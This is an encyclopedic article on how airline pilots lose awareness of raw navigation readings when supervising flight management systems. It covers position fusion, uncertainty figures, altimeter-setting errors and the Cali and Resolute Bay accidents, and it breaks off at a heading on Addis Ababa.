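# Loss of Raw-Data Awareness Among Pilots Supervising Automated Flight Management Systems

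## Raw data, flight management systems and the pilot as supervisor

Airline pilots lose raw-data awareness when they follow a computed picture of their flight and no longer know what the measurements behind it show. A modern airliner finds its position using radio receivers tuned to ground beacons, satellite receivers, and motion sensors inside the airframe. A computer called the flight management system (FMS) merges their outputs into one position estimate, which it uses to draw a moving map and calculate steering commands. The autopilot usually carries out these commands while the pilots watch. This system is precise and reliable, and it has helped make airline flying very safe. However, crews can spend hours looking at the merged result and rarely check the readings that went into it. In the rare cases when the result is wrong, those readings may be the only evidence of the error on the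 flight deck.

Raw data are readings shown as a sensor or radio receiver supplies them, before the FMS combines them or turns them into commands. "Raw" is relative, since even the distance from a radio beacon is calculated from a pulse's round-trip time. The reading's single known source matters because it lets a pilot check whether the reading agrees with another.

### One position, read two ways

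*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA report on how cockpit automation should serve pilots, describes an example of the older instruments in use. The aircraft is near a VOR, a ground beacon that gives a bearing. It is flying parallel to the beacon's 180° radial, which runs due south from the station and lies 12° to the aircraft's right. Distance measuring equipment (DME) shows 19.2 miles to the station.

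Suppose the aircraft is heading north, toward the beacon. The two readings place it south of the station and a little west of the line. It is 19.2 × sin 12°, or about 4.0 miles, from the line and has 19.2 × cos 12°, or about 18.8 miles, to run before it draws level with the beacon. During a descent, pilots estimate the distance from the line using a rule of thumb instead of trigonometry. One degree at 60 miles is roughly one mile, which gives 12 × 19.2 / 60, or 3.8 miles, and that is close enough. The pilot must then find the position on a chart, note the terrain there, and repeat the process shortly afterwards, because at 240 knots the aircraft covers four miles every minute.

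A moving map shows the same position as an aircraft symbol, with the beacon ahead and to the right and the planned route as a coloured line. The pilot sees the four-mile offset at a glance. But the symbol would look just as crisp if the estimated position were four miles out. To check the estimate, the pilot has to compare the beacon's place on the map with its raw bearing and distance.

### The equipment

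VOR and DME date from the late 1940s and early 1950s and became the common network for flying between airports. For the last few miles, pilots use the instrument landing system (ILS), a pair of radio beams leading to the runway. The localizer beam marks the runway's centreline and the glide slope beam marks the descent path. The raw ILS reading is a deviation, shown by a pointer that moves off centre as the aircraft strays from the beam.

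An inertial reference system tracks position without any outside signal. Its gyroscopes and accelerometers sense each turn and change of speed, and the system adds these up from a known starting point. Small errors accumulate, so the calculated position slowly drifts. Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS, calculate position from timed satellite signals. That position does not drift, but the signals are weak, and a transmitter on the ground can jam or imitate them.

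The autopilot moves the aircraft's controls. The earliest autopilots only held the wings level. Later ones could hold a heading and an altitude, follow a VOR radial, or capture the ILS beams. Each of these tasks is a mode that the pilot selects.

A flight director uses symbols on the main flight display to show the pilot how to pitch and bank to reach the computed path and stay on it, but it does not move the controls. Flight directors came in with jets, which needed more exact control than propeller aircraft. Billings notes that pilots found them much easier to fly than raw VOR or ILS deviations, which designers moved to the edge of the same instrument. Even then, some people worried that crews would lose sight of the raw data. An early simulator study of a moving map for NASA made the same distinction, examining hand-flown flight both with flight-director guidance and with "raw situation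 data".

The FMS stores the route, estimates the aircraft's position and supplies guidance along the route. Pilots enter instructions through a keyboard with a small text screen. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists twelve functions, including computing the position, sending commands to the autopilot and flight director, generating the map and tuning the navigation radios. The same position estimate feeds both the map and the steering, so the two will agree even when the estimate is wrong. Two flight management computers run independently and compare results, which can expose a fault in one of them but not a bad input that both have accepted. Because the FMS tunes the radios automatically, a pilot who once chose a beacon, dialled in its frequency and listened for its identifying code now has less reason to handle the raw source.

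The navigation display is the screen that shows the map. The map includes the aircraft, the route and the beacons, and the pilot can add weather and other traffic.

### From dials to screens

In the wide-body jets of the 1970s, such as the Boeing 747 and the DC-10, navigation computers could already direct the autopilot from point to point, but they were separate units. The Boeing 767 of 1982 combined navigation, thrust control, stored data and route optimisation in one system. At about the same time, cathode-ray screens began to replace dials, and pilots started to talk about the "glass cockpit".

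In older cockpits, six instruments showed attitude, heading, turn, airspeed, altitude and rate of climb, each in its own format. Others showed bearings, distances and beam deviations. Pilots had to combine these readings into an overall picture in their heads, and Billings stresses how much work that took. The map display removed most of that work. The human-factors researcher Earl Wiener reported in 1989 that pilots wanted the map more than any other feature of advanced automation.

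They had good reasons. A curved line ahead of the symbol showed where a turn would take the aircraft, and an arrow showed the wind relative to its track. Before departure, a crew could expand the map to as much as 640 nautical miles and check the whole route. A badly mistyped waypoint then stood out as a kink in the line, whereas before it had been one wrong digit in a column of coordinates. Learmount, in the trade magazine *Flight International*, adds that crews could immediately compute their arrival time and remaining fuel for any point ahead, and that they kept all the information they were used to. The raw data were therefore still available in the glass cockpit, but pilots no longer needed them to know, or to believe they knew, where they were.

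Automation also reduced the size of flight crews. Area navigation equipment had replaced the navigator some years earlier, and the new cockpits made it workable to fly with a crew of two instead of three. The navigator's job had been to calculate the aircraft's position from raw readings, which is no longer anyone's main task on the flight deck.

It is less clear whether the change reduced pilots' workload overall. The National Research Council cites a comparison in which pilots of the DC-9 and of the MD-88, its glass-cockpit descendant, flew the same simulated trip. The MD-88 pilots rated their workload slightly but statistically significantly higher. Self-ratings are weak evidence, but these fit Wiener's view that automation reduces workload in quiet cruise and increases it in busy descents, when checking the raw data matters most.

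Billings liked the map but warned that the "clarity and apparent precision of the displays can be seductive". American and British incident reports had already described flights on which the displayed position was wrong, an error pilots call map shift. Learmount reports that British Airways later compared incident reports from its glass-cockpit and older fleets and found that the glass cockpit gave crews no inherent advantage in situational awareness.

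### The pilot as supervisor

Billings sorts cockpit automation into three kinds, the first two of which come from Delmar Fadden of Boeing. Control automation, such as the autopilot, helps the pilot steer the aircraft and run its systems, or does so in the pilot's place. Information automation shows pilots the aircraft's state and position, and includes the displays and the navigation electronics behind them. Billings added management automation, which takes goals from the pilot, such as a route and a cruising height, and directs the rest of the automation to meet them. The FMS is management automation, although it also does a great deal of information work by computing a position and drawing a map. Billings treats the flight director as control automation, although it only presents a computed instruction and so also resembles information automation.

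With each step from steering to managing, the pilot acts less often and has more to watch. An autopilot makes the constant small corrections, but the pilot has to keep track of its modes. An FMS also takes over most of the heading changes and adds a stored route, a keyboard and a map. Much of this automation works by what Billings calls management by exception, in which the system continues the flight unless a pilot objects. The Airbus A320 was an early departure from this approach, since it would not start a programmed descent from cruise until a pilot took an enabling action.

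Two pilots share the supervising. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out their roles in *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017). The pilot flying is whichever pilot controls the aircraft's path at a given moment. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out any deviation from the intended path and intervenes if necessary. Under the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), the pilot flying remains in control whether the autopilot is on or off, and both pilots must be fully aware of where the aircraft is going and where it should be going.

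According to Billings's principles, the pilot must be in command and, to command, must be involved, informed and able to monitor the automation. Monitoring means comparing what the system does with what it ought to do. A pilot whose only information about the aircraft's position comes from the FMS has nothing to compare the FMS with. That pilot can still catch the autopilot deviating from the line on the map, but won't notice that the line itself is in the wrong place unless a reading independent of the FMS contradicts it.

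### Losing the raw data, and two neighbouring problems

Aviation researchers usually discuss this as situation awareness. Billings thought the term easier to understand than to define, and used it for the crew's grasp of the aircraft's condition, position and surroundings, now and in the immediate future. The engineer Mica Endsley's well-known account has three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. In the VOR example, the pilot perceives the readings of 12° and 19.2 miles, understands that the aircraft is four miles west of the line, and foresees that a descent on the present track will pass over the hills rather than the valley.

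Raw-data awareness is narrower than situation awareness. It means knowing what the underlying readings show and whether they agree with the integrated picture. It is a working term with no standard scale. Pilots lose raw-data awareness when they stop looking at the readings, have the wrong beacon tuned, or can no longer interpret the readings quickly enough to use them. They may still score well on all three of Endsley's levels, since the map is nearly always right and a pilot who trusts it nearly always knows the aircraft's true position. The loss therefore doesn't show on an ordinary flight. When the map is wrong, the same pilots will be fully confident in perceptions, interpretations and predictions that are based on wrong information.

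People often confuse loss of raw-data awareness with mode confusion, which means not knowing what the autopilot or a related system is set to do. Billings mentions an Aeromexico DC-10 that stalled at high altitude after leaving Frankfurt because its crew had mistaken the mode. A beacon bearing would not have revealed that mistake. In the opposite case, the crew know which mode is active and the autopilot follows the FMS route correctly, but the route lies two miles from where the map shows it.

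Loss of hand-flying skill is also a separate problem, though it overlaps more with loss of raw-data awareness. A pilot can fly well by hand by keeping the flight director's symbols centred, without knowing what the localizer pointer shows, or can leave the autopilot on and check every stage of the approach against the ILS. The overlap comes from the thinking that manual flight requires. The FAA counts raw-data flying as part of manual flying and describes it as doing mental work without the help of the flight director, the moving map or the FMS. Pilots disagree about how much skill is at stake. The National Research Council reports a survey of glass-cockpit pilots in eleven countries in which the share who feared losing flying skills to automation ranged from 19 to 73 percent.

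*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) gives some support for separating loss of raw-data awareness from weak manual flying and mode confusion. For the report, regulators, industry and researchers reviewed accidents, incidents and normal flights worldwide. It lists weak manual flying as one finding. Under automated systems, it lists mode confusion separately from errors that arise from information automation, the category to which loss of raw-data awareness belongs.

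In 1973 a Delta DC-9 hit a sea wall short of the runway at Boston in very poor visibility. By Billings's account, the crew probably followed a flight director set to "attitude" mode instead of "approach" mode, and did not adequately check it against the localizer and glide slope. The wrong mode made the guidance useless for the approach, and the deviations that could have revealed the error were displayed on the edge of the same instrument. Weak hand-flying can make such a situation worse, even after someone notices that the guidance and the raw data disagree. The crew may then have to abandon the computed guidance and fly by the needles. Pilots who seldom do that may put it off, or may find that keeping the aircraft steady leaves them no attention for the readings that alarmed them.

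## How the system computes a position and what the map leaves out

Pilots can use raw readings to detect some errors in the map but not others, depending on where the error entered the system. Between the sensors and the screen, the system repeatedly reduces several readings to one result, and the pilot normally sees only the final result. *Flight Management Systems*, Walter's handbook chapter from the avionics maker Smiths Industries, describes the sequence of steps that most aircraft types share, although the details differ.

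### From the sensors to a choice of source

The computation starts from the inertial reference systems, which supply a position continuously. Many Airbus types carry three and blend their outputs into one "mixed" position. The map therefore shows one aircraft symbol, not the three positions or how far apart they have drifted, although a crew can look for these on the text pages. The positions drift considerably over a long flight. In its brochure for airlines, *getting to grips with modern navigation* (2002), Airbus accepts navigation without outside updates for two hours where the required accuracy is 5 nautical miles, and for 6.2 hours where it is 10.

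Radio aids or satellites correct the drift. The system compares the inertial position with an outside fix and, by Walter's account, uses the difference to model the inertial error. If the outside signals stop, it can "coast" on the corrected inertial position for some time with little loss of accuracy. The post *Help me understand the A320 position computation* on the pilots' forum PPRuNe describes the Airbus version as a stored vector, the "bias", which the computer keeps adding to the mixed inertial position. Coasting lets a crew finish an approach after losing GPS, but a correction based on a false fix can also remain after the false signal stops. The map doesn't show the correction or how old it is.

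To compute a radio fix, the system first converts each DME distance, which is measured along the line of sight, into distance over the ground. An aircraft 30,000 feet (4.9 miles) above a beacon, with 10.0 miles showing on the DME, is √(10² − 4.9²), or about 8.7 miles, from the beacon on the map. One distance puts the aircraft somewhere on a circle, so the system needs a second distance or a VOR bearing to fix its position on that circle. It automatically picks beacons from a stored database, typically from those within 200 miles, and pairs them for the best geometry. Two circles that cross at 30° give a fix twice as uncertain as two that cross at right angles. The map shows none of these distances or crossing angles.

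A GPS receiver keeps even more of the computation out of the pilots' view, because it gives the FMS a finished position. According to a seminar presentation by Julien Bernage of Airbus (Bernage (2025), in *PBN (Performance Based Navigation)*), the receiver can compute a position with four satellites. With five, it can detect that one is faulty because the measurements no longer agree, and with six it can identify the faulty one and exclude it.

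The system then chooses which sources to use. Airbus aircraft with GPS use it first, fall back on radio beacons, and use inertial data alone if neither is available. According to the FAA's *Performance-Based Navigation (PBN) and Area Navigation (RNAV)*, some systems apply their inputs one at a time and others combine them. Boeing's *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* (2021) describes the position as a mathematical combination of inertial, radio and GPS positions. A passage that Lima posted on a flight-simulator forum, apparently from 737 technical documents, states that the computer corrects the inertial data with one type of update at a time, choosing the type with the least uncertainty. If that is right, the computer will choose a source with a small stated error even when its real error is large.

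The 737 MAX screens its inputs, suspending GPS updating when the correction looks excessive and rejecting beacons that seem unreliable. But the manual warns that a beacon in error can still pass the test, and names the minutes just after take-off as one of the most vulnerable times. The map does not show which readings the computer rejected, or how close the others came to being rejected.

### Combining two readings

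The basic way to combine two readings is a weighted average that gives more weight to the less uncertain one. Many navigation systems use a Kalman filter, which repeats this kind of average as each new measurement arrives. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017) shows that combining any number of estimates two at a time gives as good a result as combining them all at once, so the two-reading case contains the main idea.

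Let z₁ and z₂ be two readings of the same coordinate, and σ₁ and σ₂ their stated standard deviations, which express how far each reading typically falls from the truth. The best estimate and its own stated deviation are:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{z_1/\sigma_1^2 + z_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2} \qquad\qquad \hat{\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}}$$

This simplified example has one dimension and one update, leaves out speed and fault screening, and does not reproduce any manufacturer's algorithm. Suppose the aircraft's true position is 0. The inertial position is also 0, but after hours of possible drift its stated deviation is 1.0 nautical mile. A false radio fix then puts the aircraft 2.0 nautical miles to the east, with a stated deviation of 0.2 nautical miles.

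The inertial reading gets a weight of 1/1.0² = 1, and the radio fix a weight of 1/0.2² = 25. The estimate is (1 × 0 + 25 × 2.0) / 26, or 1.92 miles east. Its stated deviation is 1/√26, or about 0.20 miles. The map has shifted by nearly two miles, while the system's stated uncertainty has fallen to about a fifth of its previous value.

The reason is that the second formula uses the stated deviations but not the readings. The result would have been 0.20 whether the fix agreed exactly with the inertial position or was 20 miles away. According to *Optimal Fusion of Two Sensors*, a teaching page from the US Air Force Academy, the combined deviation is never larger than the smaller of the two input deviations. That result assumes that the two readings are independent and unbiased, as Jurado states at the start of *From Optimal Fusion to the Kalman Measurement Update*. A false fix is biased, so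 the guarantee no longer holds, but the formula still gives the same deviation. The full filter has this property too. GPS World (1997) explains that a measurement with little stated noise gets a high weight, and that including it reduces the stated uncertainty.

A reasonableness test might not help here. Given their stated deviations, the two readings should typically differ by √(1.0² + 0.2²), or 1.02 miles. The actual gap of 2.0 miles is 1.96 times that. About one pair of sound readings in twenty would be at least as far apart, so a test strict enough to reject this fix would also reject many good ones. With a fresh inertial position, whose stated deviation was 0.3 miles, the same gap would be 5.5 times the expected difference and easy to reject. Such a test is therefore weakest after a long period without updates, when the system most needs a fix.

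### What the uncertainty figure covers

Pilots can look up the system's estimate of its position uncertainty. Walter calls this figure estimated position uncertainty (EPU), Boeing calls it actual navigation performance (ANP), and older Airbus documents call it estimated position error. The word "actual" is unfortunate because the figure is an estimate. The *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* defines ANP as the radius of a circle around the computed position within which the computer is "95% certain" that the aircraft lies.

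Required navigation performance (RNP) is the limit on position uncertainty for a given airspace or procedure. Walter's default values are 12 nautical miles over the ocean, 2 en route, 1 in the terminal area around an airport and 0.5 on approach, though some modern approaches have a limit of 0.3 or less. The crew get a warning if the uncertainty figure exceeds the limit.

In the worked example, the false fix would turn this warning off. If the stated deviation is the same in both horizontal directions, the radius of the 95 percent circle is 2.45 times the deviation. Before the fix, the radius is 2.45 miles, which exceeds both the terminal and en-route limits, so the crew would have a warning. After the fix, the radius is 0.48 miles, which meets even the 0.5-mile approach limit, so the crew would have no warning even though the aircraft is four times that far from the computed position.

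Neither the FMS's uncertainty figure nor the RNP value measures the actual position error. *GNSS and PBN Generalities* (Airbus ProSky, 2015) reproduces the international definition of satellite position error, which is the difference between the estimated and actual positions. The FMS does not have the actual position, so it cannot calculate this difference. It calculates the uncertainty from what engineers know about each type of sensor, the geometry of the beacons, and the time since the last update. RNP provides even less information about the aircraft's real position, since it comes from the database, a default or the crew, and would be the same for any aircraft on that procedure.

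Real systems do somewhat better than the two-reading formula. Walter's EPU also includes how far the individual sensors' positions differ from one another, so it can grow when they disagree. This helps when the system still has a good second position to compare, but not when both positions share an error. In inertial-only flight, there may be no outside position at all. The 2002 Airbus brochure bases its time limits for such flight on the drift rate demonstrated for the equipment, so a unit drifting unusually fast has the same two-hour limit as a good one.

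Satellite navigation adds integrity monitoring, which sets a much wider bound that should contain the true position 99.999 percent of the time. On the Airbus types that Bernage describes, the crew see "GPS PRIMARY LOST" when this monitoring fails, and the system then monitors only its own accuracy estimate. A second presentation, *Approach Guidance Mode* (Bernage, 2025), says that pilots flying older types of approach need not monitor the raw data while GPS is primary but must do so once it is lost. This rule is reasonable if the likely fault is a missing or degraded signal. It does not protect against a false position that the monitoring accepts, which is why spoofing is a harder problem than jamming.

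### From the estimate to the controls

The FMS sends the map display the latitude and longitude of each route point, and the display draws the points around the aircraft symbol. The symbol is the same size whether the 95 percent circle is half a mile across or five miles. Some Boeing displays show ANP and RNP as numbers beside the map, according to an article reprinted with the Royal Aeronautical Society's *Boeing's Flight Deck* (2009). These numbers provide some of the information missing from the map, but they have the limits just described.

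Suppose the aircraft in the example is flying north, exactly on its route, when the false fix arrives. The map now puts it 1.92 miles to the right of the line. The FMS calculates this sideways distance, the cross-track error, from the position estimate and the stored route, and turns it into a bank command. Walter gives the usual rule:

*bank = (gain₁ × cross-track error) + (gain₂ × track-angle error) + planned bank*

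The gains are constants chosen to suit the aircraft, and the planned bank is zero on a straight leg. Here the system commands a left turn. The aircraft leaves its correct track and settles on a new one when the computed cross-track error reaches zero. By then it is 1.92 miles west of the route, but the display shows it on the route. The *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* tells crews to watch for two signs of this after take-off. One is a runway symbol that has moved from where it was during the ground roll. The other, more obvious sign is an abrupt heading correction when they engage lateral navigation, but it is gone once the turn is over.

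Bernage divides the distance between the aircraft and its intended path into three parts. Path definition error is the difference between the intended path and the one coded in the database. Flight technical error is the distance between the coded path and the computed position. Navigation system error is the distance between the computed position and the real one. The cross-track figure on the display measures only flight technical error, so it reads 0.0 in this example even though the total error is 1.92 miles.

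An error of the same size along the route affects height instead. If the computed position is 1.92 miles ahead of the actual position, the aircraft starts its descent 1.92 miles early. A three-degree descent loses about 318 feet per mile, so the aircraft will be roughly 610 feet too low throughout the descent, while the vertical deviation also reads zero.

The flight director shows the bank command but not the size of the cross-track error behind it. Centred symbols show only that the aircraft is banking and pitching as the computer commands, so a pilot following them could be on the route or closing on it from three miles away. The autopilot carries out the command directly, so the pilot does not have to look at it. A pilot who switches the autopilot off and follows the flight director is flying manually but is not checking the computed position. The *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*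 explains that the system uses one aircraft position and one database to calculate commands for both manual and automatic flight.

### Why agreement proves so little

After the false fix, the map shows the aircraft on its route, the director is centred and the autopilot holds the wings level. A pilot who glances across the panel sees three indications that agree, but all three depend on the estimate of 1.92 miles. This is a common-source error, in which several displays agree but are all wrong because they share one wrong input.

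Agreement between the map, flight director and autopilot is weak evidence that the position estimate is right, as some invented figures show. If the estimate is badly wrong on one flight in 1,000, and the three agree on all 1,000, then seeing them agree leaves the chance of a bad estimate at one in 1,000. A raw bearing from a beacon that the FMS is not using is better evidence. If such a bearing would fit a wrong position by luck only one time in 20, a match lowers the chance of a bad estimate to about one in 20,000. Comparing the three does check that the autopilot is following its commands and has not dropped out of the selected mode.

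A check against raw data can also miss the error. The false fix put the aircraft at 2.0 miles east and the estimate is 1.92, so a pilot who checks the map against the beacons that produced the fix will find agreement to within a tenth of a mile. The inertial position will look wrong, although it is correct. A useful check needs a source that did not contribute to the estimate, and the pilot may not know which beacons did. The *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* gives "off" as the default for DME updating, which also stops the combined VOR-DME updates. With that setting, a raw DME distance is much better evidence about the map's accuracy than it would be on an aircraft that navigates by DME.

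The two flight management computers check their results against each other, and the 737 MAX has separate messages for when the inertial and radio positions disagree, when the computed position disagrees with either of them, and when the two inertial units disagree (*737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*). Airbus aircraft have similar messages. These checks catch a failed unit or a large disagreement. But if both computers accept a false radio fix, even the comparison between the computed and radio positions will show no conflict.

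An ILS approach is better protected from FMS position errors, since the flight director and autopilot follow the radio beams rather than the FMS position. Bernage puts ILS at about 83 percent of approaches. Many systems also use the localizer to correct the lateral part of the position estimate, which usually corrects a shifted map but means that the map is not fully independent of the beam.

Newer Airbus aircraft make it harder to tell which data are raw. The receiver can produce ILS-style deviations from four different sources, so that pilots can fly every straight approach the same way. In FLS mode, the receiver computes a virtual beam from the aircraft's position and altitude and from approach data in the FMS. The pilot's task is the same as on a real ILS approach, and the mode label differs by one letter, "F-LOC" instead of "LOC". A pilot who has learned to trust the pointers as a check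 on the FMS has to notice that letter, because in FLS the pointers will repeat an FMS error.

### The same problem in height

A barometric altimeter measures air pressure and converts it into height. Since the pressure at sea level changes with the weather, the crew have to enter the current local value, known as the QNH, which they get from a broadcast or from a controller. The conversion follows from the physics of a standard atmosphere. Near sea level, a pressure difference of Δp corresponds to a height difference of

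$$\Delta h \approx \frac{RT}{pg}\,\Delta p$$

where R is the gas constant for air, T the temperature, p the pressure and g the acceleration of gravity. At 15°C and 1013 hectopascals this comes to 27.3 feet per hectopascal, which rises slightly at lower pressures. Pilots usually round it to 28.

Suppose the QNH is 1003 and both pilots set 1013. The aircraft is then about 280 feet lower than the altimeters show. The altimeters agree with each other because they have the same wrong setting.

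For a descent path based on barometric altitude, the FMS calculates vertical deviation as the altitude from the altimeter system minus the path's altitude at the aircraft's position. If the altimeter system reads 280 feet too high, the deviation reads zero when the aircraft is 280 feet below the path, and the flight director and autopilot hold it there. Over level ground, a three-degree path that is 280 feet too low reaches the surface about 0.9 nautical miles before the intended touchdown point.

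Bernage's diagrams give a minimum obstacle clearance of 250 feet in the final segment of several types of approach, so a 280-foot altimeter error can use up all of it. The error also undermines the last safeguard, the minimum altitude at which the crew must see the runway or climb away. If that minimum is 250 feet above the runway, the altimeter would not show it until the aircraft was 30 feet below runway level.

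The uncertainty figure gives no warning here either. The *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* describes a vertical version, a band around the displayed altitude that should contain the true altitude with 99.7 percent probability. The manual notes that this figure holds only if the pilot has entered the reported pressure setting. Otherwise, the system can report a narrow band around the wrong altitude.

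An ILS glide slope does not depend on air pressure, so it still leads to the runway when the altimeter setting is wrong. The altimeter and the minimum altitude remain wrong, but the altimeter now conflicts with the glide slope. Where the chart puts the glide slope at 2,000 feet, the altimeter of an aircraft on the beam will read about 2,280. An approach with barometric guidance gives pilots no such conflict to notice, because the altitude and the path depend on the same setting.

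For a long time, the crew were the only defence against a wrong altimeter setting. Airbus ProSky's 2014 training presentation, *Operational impact, approval and training*, states that "ONLY" the crew monitor the setting. In 2025, Bernage described a monitoring function that displays "NAV QNH NOT CORRECT" and tells the pilots to check the value against all sources and with air traffic control. Aircraft with this function now have an automatic check on an input that previously had none.

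### Wrong coordinates and wrong entries

The computed position can be right while the route is wrong. Each state publishes its approach procedures, a data company codes them as waypoints and legs, and the FMS decodes the result into a flight path. Bernage writes that, unlike in the older way of flying such approaches, the aircraft flies what the database contains, using its computed position, with "no more raw data". If a coder has put a waypoint two miles east of its published place, the map draws the line through the wrong point and the autopilot follows it precisely. Cross-track error is zero, and ANP is small and, in this case, correct. A raw bearing and distance will also agree with the aircraft's position on the map. To find the error, the pilot has to compare the readings, or the coded courses and distances, with the published chart.

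Wrong coordinates for a beacon are worse, since the FMS uses the same entry to calculate the position and to draw the beacon. If the system is updating from a single VOR/DME station whose stored location is two miles too far east, the computed position moves east by up to two miles, and so does the beacon symbol. The distance and bearing between them on the map still match the raw readings. Only a different beacon, GPS or a look outside would reveal the shift.

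Pilots also introduce route errors more directly, by typing them in. In AeroSafety World's *Data-Entry Errors Can Lead Aircraft Off Course* (2020), human-factors consultant Robert Baron points out that the computer will fly a wrong waypoint exactly as entered, and that crews often learn of the mistake from air traffic control. In one of his examples, taken from a confidential report to NASA, the first officer had loaded the correct departure procedure but the wrong final branch. The resulting route was real, with valid waypoints and plausible turns, but it led somewhere the controller had not cleared the aircraft to go.

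The map is most useful for catching gross entry errors. According to the National Research Council, a new route appears in white until the pilot presses the execute key, then turns into the magenta line that the aircraft will follow. Pilots can easily spot a kink in the white line, but not a wrong branch, because the FMS has no record of what the controller said and draws either branch equally well. They have to go back to the clearance to check the branch, since neither the map nor the raw data shows which one the controller assigned.

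## What accidents and airline records show

### Cali: an accurate map of the wrong route

A wrong FMS entry also contributed to the loss of American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, on the night of 20 December 1995. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people on board. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996) by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, found nothing wrong with the aircraft or the radio beacons, and the weather was clear. But Cali lies in a narrow valley between mountains of up to 14,000 feet, and the controller had no radar.

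The first officer was flying and the captain handled the radio. The controller cleared the flight to the Cali VOR and asked the crew to report passing Tulua, another VOR 43 miles before it. The captain took this as a clearance to fly straight to Cali and entered it in the FMS, which removed every waypoint in between from the map, including Tulua. A minute later the controller offered a straight-in approach to the other end of the runway, and the pilots accepted after a four-second discussion. The new procedure began at Tulua and led toward Rozo, a beacon near the runway that the chart labelled "R".

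One of the pilots then typed "R" into the FMS. The screen listed 12 beacons with that identifier, nearest first. Romeo, in Bogotá, about 132 miles to the east-northeast, was at the top. Rozo was not on the list because the database stored it only under its full name. The airline required the other pilot to approve any such change of course, but whoever chose Romeo skipped that step. The aircraft turned left, toward the mountains. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, the map display showed a white dashed line running off the map to the east-northeast, which turned solid magenta when they executed the change.

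Investigators found no sign of a position error. The map showed the aircraft in the right place and drew the route the pilot had selected. It did not show the mountains, and it showed beacons behind the aircraft only if a pilot asked for them.

The crew could have worked out from the raw data that Tulua was already behind them. A minute and a half before the crash, the captain reported being 38 miles north of Cali and asked whether the controller wanted them to go to Tulua. Tulua is 43 miles from the Cali VOR, so at a DME distance of 38 miles the aircraft was about five miles past it. The captain had read the distance without working out what it meant, which in Endsley's terms is a failure of comprehension rather than perception. Half a minute before that report, the voice recorder had also picked up Morse code resembling Tulua's identifier, so a radio was probably receiving the beacon while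 the captain searched for it in the FMS.

Listening for the Morse identifier, another traditional check, would not have helped a pilot tell Rozo from Romeo, because both had the same frequency and the same identifier.

The first officer asked "where are we?" within two minutes of the wrong turn. Both pilots eventually realised they were off course and turned right, toward the runway's extended centreline, but they had kept descending and a mountain was now in their path. The ground-proximity warning sounded 13 seconds before the recording ended. The pilots applied full power and pulled up, but neither noticed that the speedbrakes were still extended.

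Aeronautica Civil named four probable causes. One was the crew's failure to go back to basic radio navigation when the FMS became confusing, which is unusually direct official support for the importance of raw data. But the crew had also left themselves too little time for nearly everything, including the chart and the approach briefing. Breaking off the descent early enough would have saved the flight even if they hadn't interpreted any bearings.

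The same pattern had appeared in 1992, when a Thai Airways Airbus A310 hit a mountain near Kathmandu while both pilots were working at the FMS. As at Cali, the beacons they were looking for were behind them. American Airlines had used the Kathmandu accident in training for well over 95 percent of its pilots, probably including the two at Cali.

Boeing had already written software that kept the intermediate waypoints on the map, but the accident aircraft did not have it. Aeronautica Civil asked the FAA to require such changes where necessary, and to have airlines teach pilots when to stop using the FMS and return to radio navigation. The NTSB, which had assisted in the investigation, followed with 17 recommendations in its *Safety Recommendation* (1996).

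### Resolute Bay: one pilot reads the needle

On 20 August 2011, a First Air Boeing 737 hit a hill about a mile east of the runway at Resolute Bay in the Canadian Arctic, killing 12 of the 15 people on board. One pilot had read the raw data correctly and repeatedly said what it showed. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A11H0002* describes no moving map among the equipment on the aircraft, which dated from 1975. The aircraft had an autopilot, two flight directors, two compass systems and two GPS units with small screens. The captain, who was flying, therefore had to piece together the situation from several instruments, and he got it wrong in two ways.

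The first error probably occurred as the autopilot was turning the aircraft onto the localizer, when the captain pushed the control wheel a little too hard. At that stage, a force of more than four pounds would switch the autopilot from following the beam to holding a heading. One green light went out, but the flight director's green light on the same panel should have stayed on. The investigators thought both pilots probably missed the change.

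The second error was in the compasses. Magnetic compasses are unreliable so far north, so the crew had set theirs by hand, using a beacon. A mistake or inaccuracy in that setting, followed by drift, left the recorded heading about 17° too low on final approach. The captain's display showed roughly 330° and the approach course was 347°, so the aircraft seemed to be pointing 17° to the left of the course and closing on the beam from the right. Its real heading was about 346°, and the wind was pushing it 3° to the right, so it was slowly moving away from the beam.

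The localizer pointer, which follows a radio beam from the ground, was fully deflected. The GPS, which gets its position independently from satellites, also showed the aircraft to the right of its track. The radio beam was working properly, since its monitor recorded a stable signal and another aircraft flew the same approach successfully about 20 minutes after the accident.

More than two and a half minutes before the crash, the first officer commented five times in 17 seconds on how far the aircraft was from the desired track, then pointed out the pointer's full deflection, the GPS reading and the hill to the right of the runway. The captain agreed that the pointer was fully deflected, but asked how that could be when they were on the localizer, and insisted that the autopilot had captured it. With 82 seconds left, the first officer proposed abandoning the approach and then solving the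 problem. The captain continued the approach and called for go-around thrust less than a second before impact.

The flight director may have strengthened the captain's belief. On this model, it could stop giving guidance toward the beam once the aircraft was more than 2.5° off the centreline, and give guidance toward the heading selected on the captain's instrument. Investigators found that selector at 330°, the same as the false heading on the display. If it was set to 330° during the approach, the steering bars could have been centred while the localizer pointer was at its limit.

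The Resolute Bay accident is weak evidence that automation makes crews lose raw-data awareness. The aircraft had little information automation, and the first officer still read the raw data correctly but did not change the captain's mind. The captain had 5,200 hours on the type and the first officer had 103, but the investigators' figures do not show how much that difference in experience mattered.

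In its 2014 news release *TSB highlights worldwide problem with unstable approaches*, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada asked the regulator and airlines to reduce the number of unstable approaches that crews continue to a landing, and to improve communication between pilots.

### Addis Ababa: the raw data were wrong

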